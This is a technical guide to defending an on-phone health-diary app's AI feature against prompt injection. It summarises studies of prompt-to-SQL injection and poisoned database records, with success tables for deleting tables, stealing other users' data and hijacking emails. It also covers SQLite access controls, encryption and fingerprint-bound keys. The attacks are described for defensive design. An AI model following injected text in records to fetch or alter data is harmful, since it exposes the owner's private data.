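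People often say that small models, the only kind that fit on a phone, are easier to steer. The Register and Brave make this claim without measuring it. The web-page experiment by Khodayari and colleagues offers some support. Models with up to 8 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training, followed the injected instruction in 4.2% of runs, compared with 1.2% for the largest open models and 0.6% for medium-sized and closed ones. On plain text, the rate for small models reached 8%. Small models also flagged the attack less often, in under 5% of runs compared with 25% for closed models. But the experiment included only three small models, so one weak model could account for much of the difference.

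Other measurements don't show a steady improvement with size:

- *Readable Before Actionable* (2026) tested several sizes of the Qwen-2.5 model. Among those that did the ordinary task well, the attack success rate rose to 47% at 7 billion parameters and then fell to 42.5% at 14 billion. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters did the ordinary task equally well, and its rate was only 27.1%.
- *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, found that attacks succeeded in 26.3% of runs against GPT-5 but only 8.4% against its smaller relative, GPT-5-Nano.
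- *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models. They beat every model, with success rates between 0.5% and 8.5%. The model's family and training predicted its resistance better than its general ability did.

A weak model may be safer in some tests because it fails to follow any instructions, including the attacker's. Developers can't rely on this protection, because they need the model to follow the user's instructions and will replace it when a better one appears.

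Phone-sized models also differ widely in how often they refuse harmful requests. In *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026), Qwen2.5-1.5B refused every harmful request, while Phi-3.5-mini refused only 20%, although it scored best on a test of general knowledge. Compressing the models, a common way to fit them on a phone, did not consistently weaken them. Phi's refusal rate rose to 30% and Qwen's stayed at 100%. These figures concern jailbreaks, and a model that refuses to explain how to make a weapon might still obey a polite instruction in a clinic's letter. But they do show that size alone is a poor basis for choosing a model, so the developer has to test the exact model in the form the app will use.

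Local models can also be slower to fix. Google fixed Gemini on its own servers for all users 89 days after SafeBreach's report. Apple's fix came 160 days after RSAC's report, and anyone who hasn't installed the update is still exposed. Two cases can't establish which company responds faster, but fixing any model that is part of the operating system requires an update. An attacker can also practise against a local model on their own phone, where the vendor is unlikely to see the failed attempts.

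For the health diary, a model on the phone is still the better choice if it answers questions well enough, because the owner's medical history never has to reach a vendor. But the developer should give it no more access to the private entries than a cloud model would get, since the clinic's letter is equally dangerous to both.

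## How much of the database the model may read

An AI feature may need only three records to answer a question, but many designs give its model access to every record in the database. Access is broadest when the model can write its own queries in SQL, the language most databases use. The most detailed tests of this design involve web applications, but a phone app that works the same way has the same weakness.

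### From a question to a query and back

Developers rarely build this process from scratch. LangChain, a popular library for connecting language models to other software, provides it ready-made, and Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues, in *Prompt-to-SQL Injections in LLM-Integrated Web Applications*, describe how it works. In the health diary, it would go like this:

1. The app fills in a prompt template with the layout of the database (its tables and their columns), a limit on the number of results, and the owner's question, such as how many entries since March mention both migraine and bad sleep.
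2. The model writes an SQL query, and the app runs it on the database.
3. The app adds the rows that come back to the same prompt and sends it to the model again. The model then writes an answer in ordinary language.

A direct attack happens in step 2, when the model writes the query from the question. Whoever types the question can steer the model towards a query the developer never intended. The database cannot detect the attack, because the query arrives over the app's own connection and runs with all of the app's access.

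A poisoned record contains text that an attacker wrote earlier, perhaps in a letter that the owner imported. It takes effect in step 3, and only if a query returns it. The damage then depends on how many queries the app allows. LangChain's "SQL chain" runs one query per question, so after reading the record, the model can only write the answer. LangChain's "SQL agent" lets the model keep querying, so the record can make it fetch or change other data. Allowing only one query is therefore safer, but less so if the app keeps the returned rows in the conversation, where they can influence the query for the next question.

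In *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part IV*, Park tried such attacks on Pandora, an AI agent that the security company Trend Micro built for testing. Park obtained employee records even though Pandora's instructions prohibited the model from revealing them. In another scenario, a customer service worker asks for a customer's purchase history. Hostile text that the customer left in a feedback or delivery field then makes the model send a phishing email to the worker's colleagues instead of summarising the purchases. Park also warns that an attacker can plant text in a search index, which will return it whenever someone searches for something similar. Park gives no success rates.

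### Seven attacks on a test application

Pedro and colleagues measured how often attacks succeeded. They built a small job marketplace with a chatbot and a PostgreSQL database, which normally runs on a server. One table held users' names, email addresses and phone numbers, and another held job postings. The chatbot's connection could read and change everything in the database. The researchers ran seven selected attacks 20 times each with OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

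| What the attacker did | Restrictions written into the prompt | Success with one query per question | Success with several queries per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted a table | None | 100% | 100% |
| Changed records | None | 100% | 100% |
| Printed the whole users table | None | 100% | 100% |
| Deleted a table | No changes to the database | 100% | 100% |
| Read another user's data | Only the current user's data | 100% | 100% |
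| Falsified an answer through a poisoned job posting | Yes | 100% | 60% |
| Changed another user's email address through a poisoned record | Yes | Not applicable | 100% |

Two of these attacks, printing the users table and reading another user's data, steal data directly. The email attack can also lead to theft, because an attacker who controls the email address on an account can reset its password.

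LangChain's standard template instructs the model to limit the number of rows and never to request every column, but nothing in the software enforced this. When the researchers asked for the contents of the users table, the model wrote a query that named all five columns one by one and set no row limit.

The researchers then added stricter instructions. One told the model to return only the current user's data, and the app filled in that user's ID. This stopped some attacks, but another attack retrieved a different user's email address in all 20 runs. An instruction not to change the database stopped a blunt attempt to delete a table but failed against a more careful one. Pedro and colleagues know of no way to write an instruction that is certain to work against every input. Google still recommends telling the model never to reveal personal information. The instruction takes almost no effort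 to add and may discourage casual snooping, but the app has to remain safe when the model ignores it.

The 100% figures are for attacks the researchers had already refined, and a first attempt would do worse. The study also collected 361 attack prompts aimed at the test application, and 75 of them (21%) achieved their goal, which is still a serious rate if the attacker can keep trying.

The researchers tested the attacks on seven models in all. Guanaco and Tulu made too many mistakes to run the version with several queries. The restricted attacks worked on the other five, though one worked only partly on PaLM 2 and Llama 2, which changed the victim's email address but then either mentioned this in the answer or kept repeating the change. GPT-4 was the hardest to manipulate.

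All seven models date from 2023. Newer models resist attacks better, although attackers in the 2026 public competition still beat every model they faced. The older study is therefore a poor guide to how often a current model would write a harmful query, but it is more useful for predicting what happens afterwards, because the database will run the query whichever model wrote it.

### Five real applications and an automated attacker

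Pedro and colleagues also hired two security analysts to attack five open-source applications from GitHub: Dataherald, qabot, Na2SQL and two sample programs built with the Streamlit toolkit. They ran private copies to avoid attacking anyone's live service. Each analyst had up to three hours per application and tried three kinds of attack: making forbidden changes, falsifying an answer through a poisoned record, and using a poisoned record to trigger several queries.

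The analysts succeeded in 22 of the 23 combinations in which an attack could apply across the five applications and two models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They did not try to get around restrictions on reading, because none of the applications had any.

Two limits in the applications' code did work. Dataherald rejected any query that would change the database, which blocked the forbidden changes and the attack that relied on several queries. Na2SQL ran only one query per question, so a poisoned record could not trigger another. Neither limit stopped a poisoned record from falsifying an answer.

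The researchers then tried to automate the analysts' work. They trained a small language model, Mistral 7B, on the 361 prompts and machine-written variations of them, and gave it up to 40 attempts at each of the 23 combinations. It succeeded in 11, or 48%. The researchers describe this as 48% of the analysts' attacks, but the analysts had succeeded in only 22 combinations, so the tool reproduced half of their successes. It succeeded in 9 of the 11 combinations that used GPT-3.5, but only 2 of the 12 that used GPT-4. A developer could use a tool like this as a low-effort first test, but if it found nothing, that would be weak evidence that an app with a strong model is safe.

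*Words Become SQL* (Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues, 2025), a later article for software practitioners, cites three entries in public catalogues of software flaws. In these cases, it says, popular frameworks ran model-written SQL with little filtering. It adds that the catalogues include tools that developers had assumed were read-only, but attackers could get around that restriction. Developers should therefore test a framework's "read-only" setting before they trust it.

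Public reports of attackers destroying a company's database this way remain rare. Pedro and colleagues attribute this to limited disclosure and the newness of the technology, though it may also be that few attackers have tried. Pedro and colleagues advise developers not to rely on a stronger model's resistance, because in their tests it did not stop determined attackers.

### Four defences and what they cost

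Pedro and colleagues built four defences into an add-on for LangChain called LangShield.

**Query filtering** checks each query before the database runs it and rejects everything except SELECT, the SQL command that reads data. This stopped the attacks that deleted tables or changed records, including the one that changed the email address, and added an average of 0.7 milliseconds. It does not prevent theft, because stealing data requires only SELECT.

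**Query rewriting** replaces each mention of a sensitive table with a smaller version that contains only the rows the user may see. If user 5's chatbot writes a query for everyone's email address, the database runs it only on user 5's rows. Rewriting took 1.87 milliseconds on average and stopped both attacks that stole data. Whatever query an attacker persuades the model to write, it returns only the permitted rows, as long as the rewriting code catches every mention of the table.

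**Preloading** means that the app fetches the relevant data in advance and puts it in the prompt, so the model needs to query the database less. According to the study, this stopped the same two thefts. In LangShield, however, the model can still send a query if the preloaded data does not answer the question. Preloading is a firm limit only if the developer removes the model's ability to query the database.

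Preloading also makes prompts longer, which raises cost and delay. The preloaded data quickly fills the context window of a model that runs on the phone. A diary entry of 1,000 characters is roughly 250 tokens, so 16 entries would fill the 4,000 tokens that Apple's on-device model can handle, leaving no space for the question or the reply.

**A second model** can act as a guard by inspecting the returned rows before the main model receives them. This was the only one of the four that stopped a poisoned record from falsifying an answer. The researchers tested three versions on 60 of the analysts' malicious prompts:

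| What the guard received or did | Detected with GPT-3.5 | Detected with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Rows only | 55% | 98% |
| Rows and the user's question | 88% | 95% |
| Rows and question, with a written assessment first | 100% | 93% |

Rebuff, a general prompt injection detector, caught 78% and 80% of the same prompts. The best guard raised no false alarms on 150 harmless results, but GPT-4 wrote those results, and real data is likely to be messier.

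In a larger test with 1,120 prompts, the guard caught 99.55% and missed about five. Many of the prompts were machine-written variations on ones the analysts had written to fool the applications, not the guard. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker who knew about the guard could target it directly.

The guard was also the slowest defence. Adding a small, fast classifier in front of it cut the total time for the 60 prompts from 147 seconds to 64. The study reports an average of 0.43 seconds per check, but 64 seconds for 60 prompts is about 1.07 seconds each. Most people would tolerate either delay in a chat. On a phone, a guard model would also use memory and battery. If it ran on a server, the app would have to send it the diary entries that the developer wanted to keep on the phone.

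Filtering and rewriting suit phones much better because they take a couple of milliseconds and need no model. But the researchers' first recommendation to developers is to avoid model-written SQL where possible and use queries a programmer wrote in advance.

### What SQLite can enforce on a phone

On a PostgreSQL server, an administrator can create a separate account for the chatbot and let it read only certain tables. SQLite has no accounts or roles. It leaves out GRANT and REVOKE, the usual SQL commands for giving and withdrawing access, because its database is an ordinary file and only the operating system's file permissions apply. Those permissions give the app full access to its own files, so the developer has to build any narrower limit into the app. There are four main ways to do this.

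The simplest restriction is a read-only connection. The app opens the database a second time for the AI feature, with a setting that prevents changes. Hostile text then cannot delete or alter the diary through that connection, but it can still make the model read every entry.

An authorizer callback gives finer control. SQLite's *Compile-Time Authorization Callbacks* describes it as a function that the developer writes and SQLite runs while it prepares a query, before reading any data. For each action in the query, SQLite passes details to the function, such as the names of the table and column. The function can allow the action, reject the whole query, or let the query continue with an empty value in place of the column. The diary's developer could allow only SELECT and reject any query that reads the login token.

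The authorizer is off by default, and each connection can have only one. The developer has to keep it in place while the query runs, because SQLite may prepare the query again if the table layout changes. A query could still count rows whose values are returned empty, so the developer should reject the query to hide how many private entries exist.

The authorizer checks access by table and column, not by row, so it cannot separate private entries from ordinary ones in the same table. A view, which is a saved query that behaves like a table, can do this by showing only the date and text of the diary's ordinary entries. The model could still bypass the view by querying the original table, but SQLite also gives the authorizer the name of the view that a read came through. The developer can therefore allow reads of the entries table through the restricted view and reject direct ones. A small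 mistake in this rule would expose the whole table, so the developer should test it with queries designed to bypass the view. A full-text search index may keep copies of the entries in its own tables, which need the same rule.

Leaving a sensitive table out of the layout given to the model does little to protect it. The attackers in the PostgreSQL study started without knowing the layout and got the chatbot to reveal it. A model can also guess an obvious table name, and SQLite lists all its tables in a table that a query can read. The authorizer should block queries from reading that list too.

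Separate database files are easier to implement correctly. The developer puts the 200 private entries and the login token in one file and the ordinary entries in another, then opens only the second file for the AI feature. The private file can also have its own encryption key. But the app has to move an entry between files whenever the owner changes that entry's privacy setting, and the app's normal search has to look in both files.

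The SQL command ATTACH can undo this separation by opening another database file on the same connection. SQLite's *Defense Against The Dark Arts* recommends that apps accepting SQL from untrusted sources reduce the number of files a query can attach from the default of 10 to 0. It also recommends lower limits on the length and complexity of queries, a setting that prevents anyone from using SQL to deliberately corrupt the file, and a timer that aborts slow queries. These precautions mainly prevent crashes and freezes, which a model that can write any query can also cause, even by accident.

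Android and iOS do not offer all of these controls in the same way:

| Control | What it still allows | Android's standard database classes | iOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only connection | Reading everything in the file | Available | Available |
| Authorizer callback | Reading every row of a permitted table | Not available | Available through SQLite's C functions |
| Restricted view | Reading the original table directly, unless an authorizer blocks it | Available, but not enforceable without an authorizer | Available and enforceable |
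| Separate database files | Reading everything in the open file, and other files through ATTACH | Available, but with no setting to limit ATTACH | Available, with a setting to limit ATTACH |

Android Developers' *SQLiteDatabase* lists a flag for opening a database read-only and a method for starting a read-only transaction, but no method for setting an authorizer. Android Developers' *android.database.sqlite*, which covers versions up to API level 37, lists no authorizer class either. Ahmed Ibrahim's *Add API support for sqlite3_set_authorizer()*, a change to Android's source code, contains code that would let developers set an authorizer for each query, and gives untrusted SQL as a reason. Ordinary apps cannot rely on this feature because it is missing from the published list.

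An Android developer who needs an authorizer can include a separate copy of SQLite in the app and call its C functions. Android Developers also provides a driver with its own copy of SQLite, which has been able to open databases read-only since a test version in June 2024. Developers who stay with the standard classes should use separate database files and reject anything but a single SELECT statement, which also blocks ATTACH.

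iOS includes SQLite as a system library that apps can call directly, so an iPhone app can use an authorizer without adding its own copy. Core Data manages the database connection itself. A developer who uses it would need a separate SQLite file for any queries that the model writes.

### Limits for a database with one owner

Query rewriting worked well in the job marketplace because each row belonged to a particular user. In the health diary, every row belongs to the same person, so a rule that limits the model to the current user's rows would let it read all 5,000 entries and would not prevent theft. The same rewriting code can still help if the developer gives it different conditions.

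The app should first limit the model to the data its current task needs. Summarising a letter from a clinic, for example, requires the letter but no diary entries. If the model has no access to the diary during that task, hostile text in the letter cannot make it leak an entry, even if the text takes full control of the model. The app has to determine the task from the button the owner pressed, because if the model chose the task, the hostile text could control that choice. The app also has to keep the summary out of later conversations about the diary, because the summary could carry the hostile text into them.

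It is easy to limit the model's access by sensitivity if the owner has already marked some entries as private. The AI feature should leave these out by default. But owners forget to mark things, so the other 4,800 entries will include some they would hate a stranger to read.

A date limit stops the model from reading old entries. If the owner has written at a steady rate since the start of 2019, the last twelve months contain about 600 of the 4,800 ordinary entries. Some questions, such as when the headaches began, need older entries. The owner could extend the range with an on-screen date picker, which hostile text in the prompt cannot operate.

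The app should limit the number of characters it passes to the model, as well as the number of rows. SQL can combine many entries into a single row, so a model that may return only 20 rows could still return the whole diary. The app has to enforce these limits itself, because the model might not follow a limit written in the prompt.

### Free queries or a narrow tool

A developer who applies all these limits to model-written SQL has to write filters, rewriting rules and perhaps an authorizer, and make sure they work for every query a model might produce. A narrow tool avoids most of this work. The developer writes one query in advance, with gaps for a few values, and the model can only fill in those gaps. The database treats whatever the model supplies as a value, never as SQL, so the model cannot name another table or remove a condition.

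The single-contact lookup that Google recommends is a tool of this kind. Google also warns against requesting a sensitive permission, such as access to contacts, just to supply data to a model, unless the feature depends on it.

If a contact lookup tool accepts an empty name, or matches every contact that contains the letter "a", one call could return most of the address book. Even a strict version returns one contact per call, and an attacker who controls the model can make it try a list of common names. The developer needs to limit the number of calls as well as the number of results.

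For the diary, a search tool could work like this:

1. The model supplies a search phrase, and optionally a date range and a choice of oldest or newest first.
2. The app rejects phrases that are too short and dates outside the permitted range.
3. The app puts the values into a fixed query that covers only ordinary entries, and runs it on a read-only connection.
4. The app returns at most three entries, each cut off at 1,000 characters, and adds one to a count of calls.
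5. After ten calls, the app refuses further searches until the session ends.

An attacker who completely controls the model can then get at most 30 entries in a session, or 0.6% of the diary. The table compares this with designs that let the model read more.

| What the model can use | Most entries it can read in one session | Share of the diary | What the owner loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free queries on the whole database | 5,000, plus the login token if it is in the same database | 100% | Nothing |
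| Free queries on ordinary entries | 4,800 | 96% | Answers about private entries |
| Free queries on ordinary entries from the last year | About 600 | 12% | Answers about earlier years, unless the owner extends the range |
| Search tool with three entries per call and ten calls | 30 | 0.6% | Accurate counts, long-term patterns and private entries |

Limiting what the model may read makes it less useful. The search tool can find when the headaches began by retrieving the oldest matching entries, but it cannot reliably count the entries since March that mention both migraine and bad sleep if there are more than 30. It may also miss an entry that describes a migraine without using the word, and the model could then give a confident answer based on the wrong three entries.

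The developer can restore some of these answers with tools that return only a number. A counting tool could report that 41 entries match without passing any of their text to the model. A count can still reveal a secret, since an attacker may only want to know whether the name of a disease appears at all. The developer could limit the tool to symptoms that the owner has chosen to track, and count its calls toward the same limit of ten. For anything more complicated, the app can draw a chart with ordinary code and show it to the owner without involving the model.

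The 0.6% share measures how much data is stolen, not how much harm the theft causes. A thief gets very little of the diary, but the first three entries may contain everything they want to know about a particular diagnosis. The tool limits what hostile text in the returned records can make the model fetch next, but it doesn't remove that text.

Repeated sessions also weaken the cap. At 30 entries a session, an attacker could copy all 4,800 ordinary entries in 160 sessions. This would take two hours and forty minutes if someone holding the phone could reset the count by opening a new chat and each session took a minute. A poisoned record takes effect only when the owner asks a question that brings it into the prompt, so it has fewer chances, but it can remain in the diary for years.

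The app should therefore keep a second count that a new chat does not reset. With a limit of 60 entries a day, copying the ordinary entries would take at least 80 days. The owner would reach that limit after 20 full searches, which could easily happen on the day before a medical appointment. The app could then ask for a fingerprint before allowing more, which would let the owner continue but stop someone who has borrowed the unlocked phone.

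## Which encryption protects against which attacker

Encryption at rest keeps stored data scrambled until a program with access to the key reads it. This works well against a thief who takes the phone but does little against hostile text, because the AI feature is part of the program that has the key. The exception is data whose key the feature cannot use.

Phones encrypt their storage, and app developers can add further layers of encryption. The layers differ in when the data becomes readable and which code can then read it.

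### What the phone encrypts by default

Every phone launched with Android 10 or later must use file-based encryption, which can encrypt different files with different keys. According to the Android Open Source Project's documentation, an app's files go by default into storage that can't be read after a restart until the owner enters a PIN, pattern or password. It then stays readable even when the screen is locked again. A separate area is readable as soon as the phone starts, so that an alarm can ring after an overnight restart. The diary could keep its reminder times there, but nothing about the owner's health.

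A four-digit PIN has 10,000 possible values. Android slows each guess with a calculation that takes about 25 milliseconds, but at that speed a computer could try every PIN in about four minutes. The main protection is secure hardware in the phone, which limits how often anyone can guess.

According to Apple, an iPhone creates a new 256-bit key for each file. Each app assigns its files to one of four classes, which determine when the phone can decrypt them. The table uses the definitions in Apple's *Data Protection classes*.

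| Class | When the app can read the file | What the diary could keep there |
|---|---|---|
| Complete Protection | Until shortly after the phone locks (10 seconds if it asks for the passcode immediately) | The database of entries |
| Protected Unless Open | As above, but the app can also create a file and write to it while the phone is locked | A clinic's letter that downloads in the background |
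| Protected Until First User Authentication (the default for apps) | From the first unlock after a restart until the next restart | Reminder times |
| No Protection | Whenever the phone is on | Nothing |

People rarely restart their phones, so a stolen phone has usually been unlocked at least once since it was turned on. The thief still faces the lock screen, but the keys that decrypt most apps' files are in the phone's memory, and someone who can break into the running system may be able to read those files. An iPhone developer can prevent this by choosing Complete Protection, but the app then can't open its database in the background while the phone is locked.

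To get the same effect on Android, a developer has to encrypt the data inside the app with a key that works only while the phone is unlocked. Google's *KeyGenParameterSpec.Builder* describes this setting but warns about bugs in Android 12 to 14, which Android 15 fixed. One of them deleted such keys if the owner removed the screen lock, and any data encrypted with a deleted key is lost.

Once a file is readable, both systems decrypt it for any code in the app, including the AI feature.

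### Encryption that the app adds

Whole-database encryption adds a second layer of encryption with a key that the app controls. For example, SQLCipher, Zetetic's modified version of SQLite, encrypts the database in pages of 4,096 bytes and decrypts only the pages that a query needs, according to Zetetic's *Design*. The developer's existing queries work as before, and looking up a single record can take as little as 5% longer.

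SQLCipher also encrypts the write-ahead log, so recent and deleted entries are not stored in it as readable text. It does not encrypt some of SQLite's other temporary files, so Zetetic tells developers to keep that temporary data in memory.

An app that uses SQLCipher has to supply the key before its first query, according to Zetetic's *SQLCipher API*. After that, queries on the open database return readable rows. If a diary app's AI model writes a query for every entry since 2019, SQLCipher will decrypt them all.

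Developers can also encrypt individual fields, such as the text of each private entry, before saving them. A query on that column then returns encrypted text, even if the model wrote the query and the database is open. Only the app's decryption function can make it readable. This gives some protection against hostile text, provided no tool calls that function for the model.

Once a field is encrypted, the database can no longer search it. Good encryption gives a different result each time, even for the same text, and Google's key settings require this by default. An SQL query therefore can't find "migraine" in an encrypted column. A developer who solves this by building a search index of the decrypted text has stored the private entries in readable form again.

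Android developers used to have a ready-made tool, EncryptedSharedPreferences, for small values such as login tokens. It encrypted a settings file automatically. Google deprecated the whole library that contained it in April 2025 and released the last version on 30 July 2025, according to the library's release notes, *Security*. Google now recommends Android's standard functions together with direct use of the Android Keystore.

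Google's reference page for EncryptedSharedPreferences lists ordinary SharedPreferences, which has no encryption of its own, as the replacement. A developer who makes only that change will store the login token as readable text inside the app's folder.

Include Security's *EncryptedSharedPreferences is Dead* (2026) says Google deprecated EncryptedSharedPreferences partly because it behaved inconsistently across manufacturers and Android versions. It says Google wants developers to move settings to DataStore, a newer storage library, and to use Tink, an encryption library, more directly. For developers who can choose their own encryption method, Android Developers recommends the standard cipher AES with 256-bit keys, and it recommends the Keystore for apps that need greater key security.

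### Keys that stay in hardware

An app that uses the Android Keystore never has to handle the key. According to Google's *Android Keystore system*, the app passes encrypted data to a system process, which decrypts it and returns the readable data. On phones with suitable hardware, the key stays in a protected area of the main processor or in a separate security chip.

The iPhone equivalent is the Secure Enclave, a key manager isolated from the main processor. Apple's *Protecting keys with the Secure Enclave* says the Enclave works only with one type of elliptic-curve key and only with keys it created. The Keychain can also hold ordinary keys, but an app that uses one has a readable copy in memory for a short time.

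This hardware mainly prevents keys from being copied. *KeyDroid* (Blessing, Anderson and Beresford, 2026), a study of 490,119 Android apps, describes the benefit as stopping an attacker who has compromised the operating system from extracting keys and other credentials. According to Google, such an attacker may still be able to use any app's keys on that phone.

SQLCipher decrypts data inside the app, so it can't work with a key that never leaves the hardware. The usual solution is to create a random database key, encrypt it with a hardware key and store the encrypted copy. When the diary opens, the hardware decrypts the database key, and the app keeps it in memory while the database is open. This protects the entries from someone who has copied only the files, but someone who can also read the app's memory on a rooted phone could take the database key and use it to decrypt the files on any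 computer.

The same arrangement protects backups, because the hardware key stays on the phone. For the same reason, an owner who restores the diary to a new phone cannot open the database unless the developer has provided another way to recover the key.

### Why a strong cipher doesn't stop hostile text

The argument against relying on encryption has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The app must decrypt an entry before the model can use it.
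2. The AI feature acts with the app's access, so it can get anything that the app can decrypt.
3. Hostile text can influence which entries the feature requests.
4. Therefore, hostile text can make the feature fetch entries in readable form, however strong the cipher is.

The attacker doesn't have to break the encryption, because the app decrypts the entries as part of its normal operation. A 256-bit key would therefore protect the entries from this attacker no better than a 128-bit key.

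This is the confused deputy problem. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code, could write to its own folder because it kept usage statistics there. The same folder held the company's billing file. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The user didn't have permission to change that file but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

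Hardy traces the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority. It had the user's permissions for the user's work and its own permission for the statistics, with no way to specify which one it was using. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until someone gave the compiler access to the folder. Similarly, the diary's function for decrypting entries for the screen could be safe for years, then become unsafe when a developer connects it to a model that also reads letters from strangers.

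Hardy's fix for ordinary programs of this kind was to give the program file references that each carry permission to use a particular file. The compiler would write its statistics with its own reference and the debugging output with one from the user, so it could not confuse the two.

Language models are "inherently confusable" deputies because they don't separate instructions from data, writes David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025). He doubts that anyone will ever eliminate prompt injection the way fixed queries eliminate SQL injection, and recommends safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do.

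Keeping an encryption key in hardware does not stop an attacker from stealing data by sending hostile text to an app's AI feature. According to Apple's document, an app receives only the output of the Secure Enclave's operations, but when the app decrypts a diary entry, that output is the entry. Google accepts that an attacker who takes over an app's process might be able to use its keys, though not extract them. An attacker who sends hostile text doesn't need to take over the process, because the app uses the key for them while working as its developer designed it.

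The Keystore can't distinguish the diary's reading screen from its AI feature either, because both normally have the same user ID. According to the Android Open Source Project, the Keystore identifies the caller by the app's user ID, which prevents one app from using another's keys. On iPhones, a system service decides which apps can access each Keychain item, according to Apple's *Keychain data protection*, and apps from one developer can share items.

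Developers can do little about the first premise, because an app has to decrypt data to use it. Better models weaken the third premise but don't remove it. The second premise is the one developers can change, by making sure the AI feature cannot use every key the app has.

### Separate stores with separate keys

Hostile text usually can't run its own code, so it can only influence what the model writes and which tools the model requests. If none of those tools gives access to a particular key, an attacker can't use that key through the text, even though another part of the same app can.

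In the diary, the separate file of private entries can have its own key. According to SQLite's documentation, its paid encryption extension lets one app have several encrypted files open at once, each with a different key. The app gives the private file's key only to the screen where the owner reads private entries. The AI feature uses a separate database connection, which never receives that key.

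Even if the feature is designed to leave the private file unopened, encrypting that file under its own key protects against mistakes. If a filter fails and a model-written query attaches the private file, the query still needs the key. This only helps if the code keeps the key away from the feature. If an app loads both keys at startup and searches both files through one shared function, encryption no longer separates the two files.

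Some attackers can run their own code inside the app, such as the web code that could be loaded into Oversecured's companion app or a malicious advertising library. This code might call the private screen's functions directly. To protect the private entries from it, the developer needs a condition that the phone enforces outside the app.

### Keys that need a fingerprint

A user-presence key works only after the phone has checked the owner's fingerprint, face or passcode. On Android, secure hardware normally enforces the check. On iPhones, the Secure Enclave evaluates a Keychain item's access rules and releases the item only if someone passes the check. An AI model can't pass either check by generating text.

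Some apps show a fingerprint prompt without tying it to a key. When the fingerprint matches, the app decrypts the data with a key that would have worked without it. GitHub's *Insecurely generated keys for local authentication* warns that an attacker holding the phone can bypass such a check by interfering with the running app. To prevent this, the developer has to specify, when creating the key, that using it requires authentication.

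#### At each use or for a time window

Android lets the developer require the user to authenticate for every use of a key, or allow use for a set number of seconds after the user authenticates. In the current function, a duration of 0 means every use. The older function used −1 for this, so developers updating old code need to change the value to 0.

A time window is more convenient, but a check made for another purpose can start it. According to Google's documentation, one successful check authorises every key that has a time window. If the diary asks for a fingerprint before exporting a PDF, that fingerprint could also unlock the private entries. Unlocking the phone can start the window too. With a five-minute window, the owner might unlock the phone to look at a message, then open the diary and ask for a summary of a letter while the key to the private entries is still usable.

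An iPhone app can require the user to authenticate whenever it reads a Keychain item. Apple's *Accessing Keychain Items with Face ID or Touch ID* describes an optional grace period of up to five minutes after the user unlocks the phone with Touch ID, during which they don't have to authenticate again. The developer should leave the grace period off for private entries.

iPhone developers can also weaken the check by reusing an authentication context, the object that records whether the owner has passed. By default, the system creates a new one for each read and then discards it. If the app supplies a context that has already passed, Apple's *kSecUseAuthenticationContext* says, the read succeeds without asking the owner. An app that keeps one context to avoid annoying its owner may therefore check only once. A developer's forum post, *LAContext and its usage in context of Local Authentication*,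 quotes a comment in Apple's own sample code that warns about this behaviour.

A fingerprint check controls the use of a key, and that key may unlock far more than one entry. If the fingerprint releases the key to a private database of 200 entries, one touch opens all of them, and they stay open until the app closes the database and erases the key from memory. If the app instead encrypts each entry so that reading it requires a separate use of the hardware key, one touch opens one entry. Reading all 200 would then take 200 touches, which would slow a thief considerably but also annoy an owner who wanted to browse.

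The app can save a new entry without asking for a fingerprint. Android restricts the use of secret and private keys but not public keys, so the app can encrypt entries with a public key at any time and require a fingerprint to decrypt them with the matching private key.

#### When the owner opens the key during an attack

The diary's owner might import a letter containing hostile text and ask the AI feature to compare it with some private entries. The phone requests a fingerprint, and the owner gives it because they asked for the comparison. The letter and the private entries are now in the same prompt. The key has worked correctly, but the attacker's text can influence what the model does with the entries.

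A fingerprint confirms that the owner is present, but not that they wanted the request the model made. Hostile text might also trigger a request when the owner expects a fingerprint prompt, and many people will approve it out of habit.

The simplest precaution is never to give private entries to the AI feature and to show them only on an ordinary screen. If the owner needs the model's help with one, the app can let them select it by hand, request a fingerprint for that entry alone and start a new conversation with no imported text. The fingerprint prompt should name the entry. On iPhones, developers can supply the prompt's explanation. The app's own code should write it, because hostile text could lead the model to give an innocent-sounding reason.

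David C cites a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Under this rule, the AI feature should not be able to open the owner's private entries while reading the clinic's letter, because the clinic has no right to open them.

#### When protection locks out the owner

Strict settings can make the owner's data permanently unreadable. By default, an Android key that accepts only fingerprints or faces becomes permanently useless if anyone registers a new fingerprint or face. This stops a thief who knows the passcode from adding their own fingerprint to use the key, but an owner who registers a second thumb could lose all 200 private entries. Removing the screen lock also permanently disables user-presence keys.

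The developer therefore needs a recovery method, such as a second encrypted copy of the database key that the owner can open with a written recovery code. The code must not be stored in the diary, where the AI feature could find it.

An ordinary counter in the app, like the one for the narrow search tool, can limit theft by refusing further requests while leaving the encryption key intact. Android 12 and later can also limit how many times an app may use a key, but the Keystore deletes the key when the count runs out, so hostile text that caused repeated reads could lock the owner out.

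### Copies that escape the encryption

Closing a key doesn't affect text that the app has already decrypted. If the diary adds private entries to its search index while they are open, the index will still contain them after the key closes. A search for "headache" could then put a private entry into the prompt without requiring a fingerprint. Chat histories, remembered facts and the memory of a model running on the phone can also retain private text after the key closes.

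Encrypting the index with the main database's key would protect it from a thief but not from the AI feature, which uses that key. The private entries need either no index or a separate one encrypted with their own key. The app should also clear decrypted text from memory when the owner leaves the private screen. SQLCipher wipes its own memory before freeing it, but it can't erase a copy the app has put in a prompt.

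### Secrets that the model never needs

The diary's login token is simpler to protect, because the model doesn't need it to answer questions about headaches. The developer can store it in the Keychain, or encrypt it with a Keystore key, and let only the networking code read it. After the model calls a tool that contacts the server, that code adds the token to the tool's request. The token never enters a prompt, so an attacker can't trick the model into revealing it.

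Tools can still use the permissions the token grants. If one of them downloads the owner's account history, hostile text may be able to trigger the download even if the token itself is never exposed. The developer has to limit that tool just as they would limit one that reads the local database.

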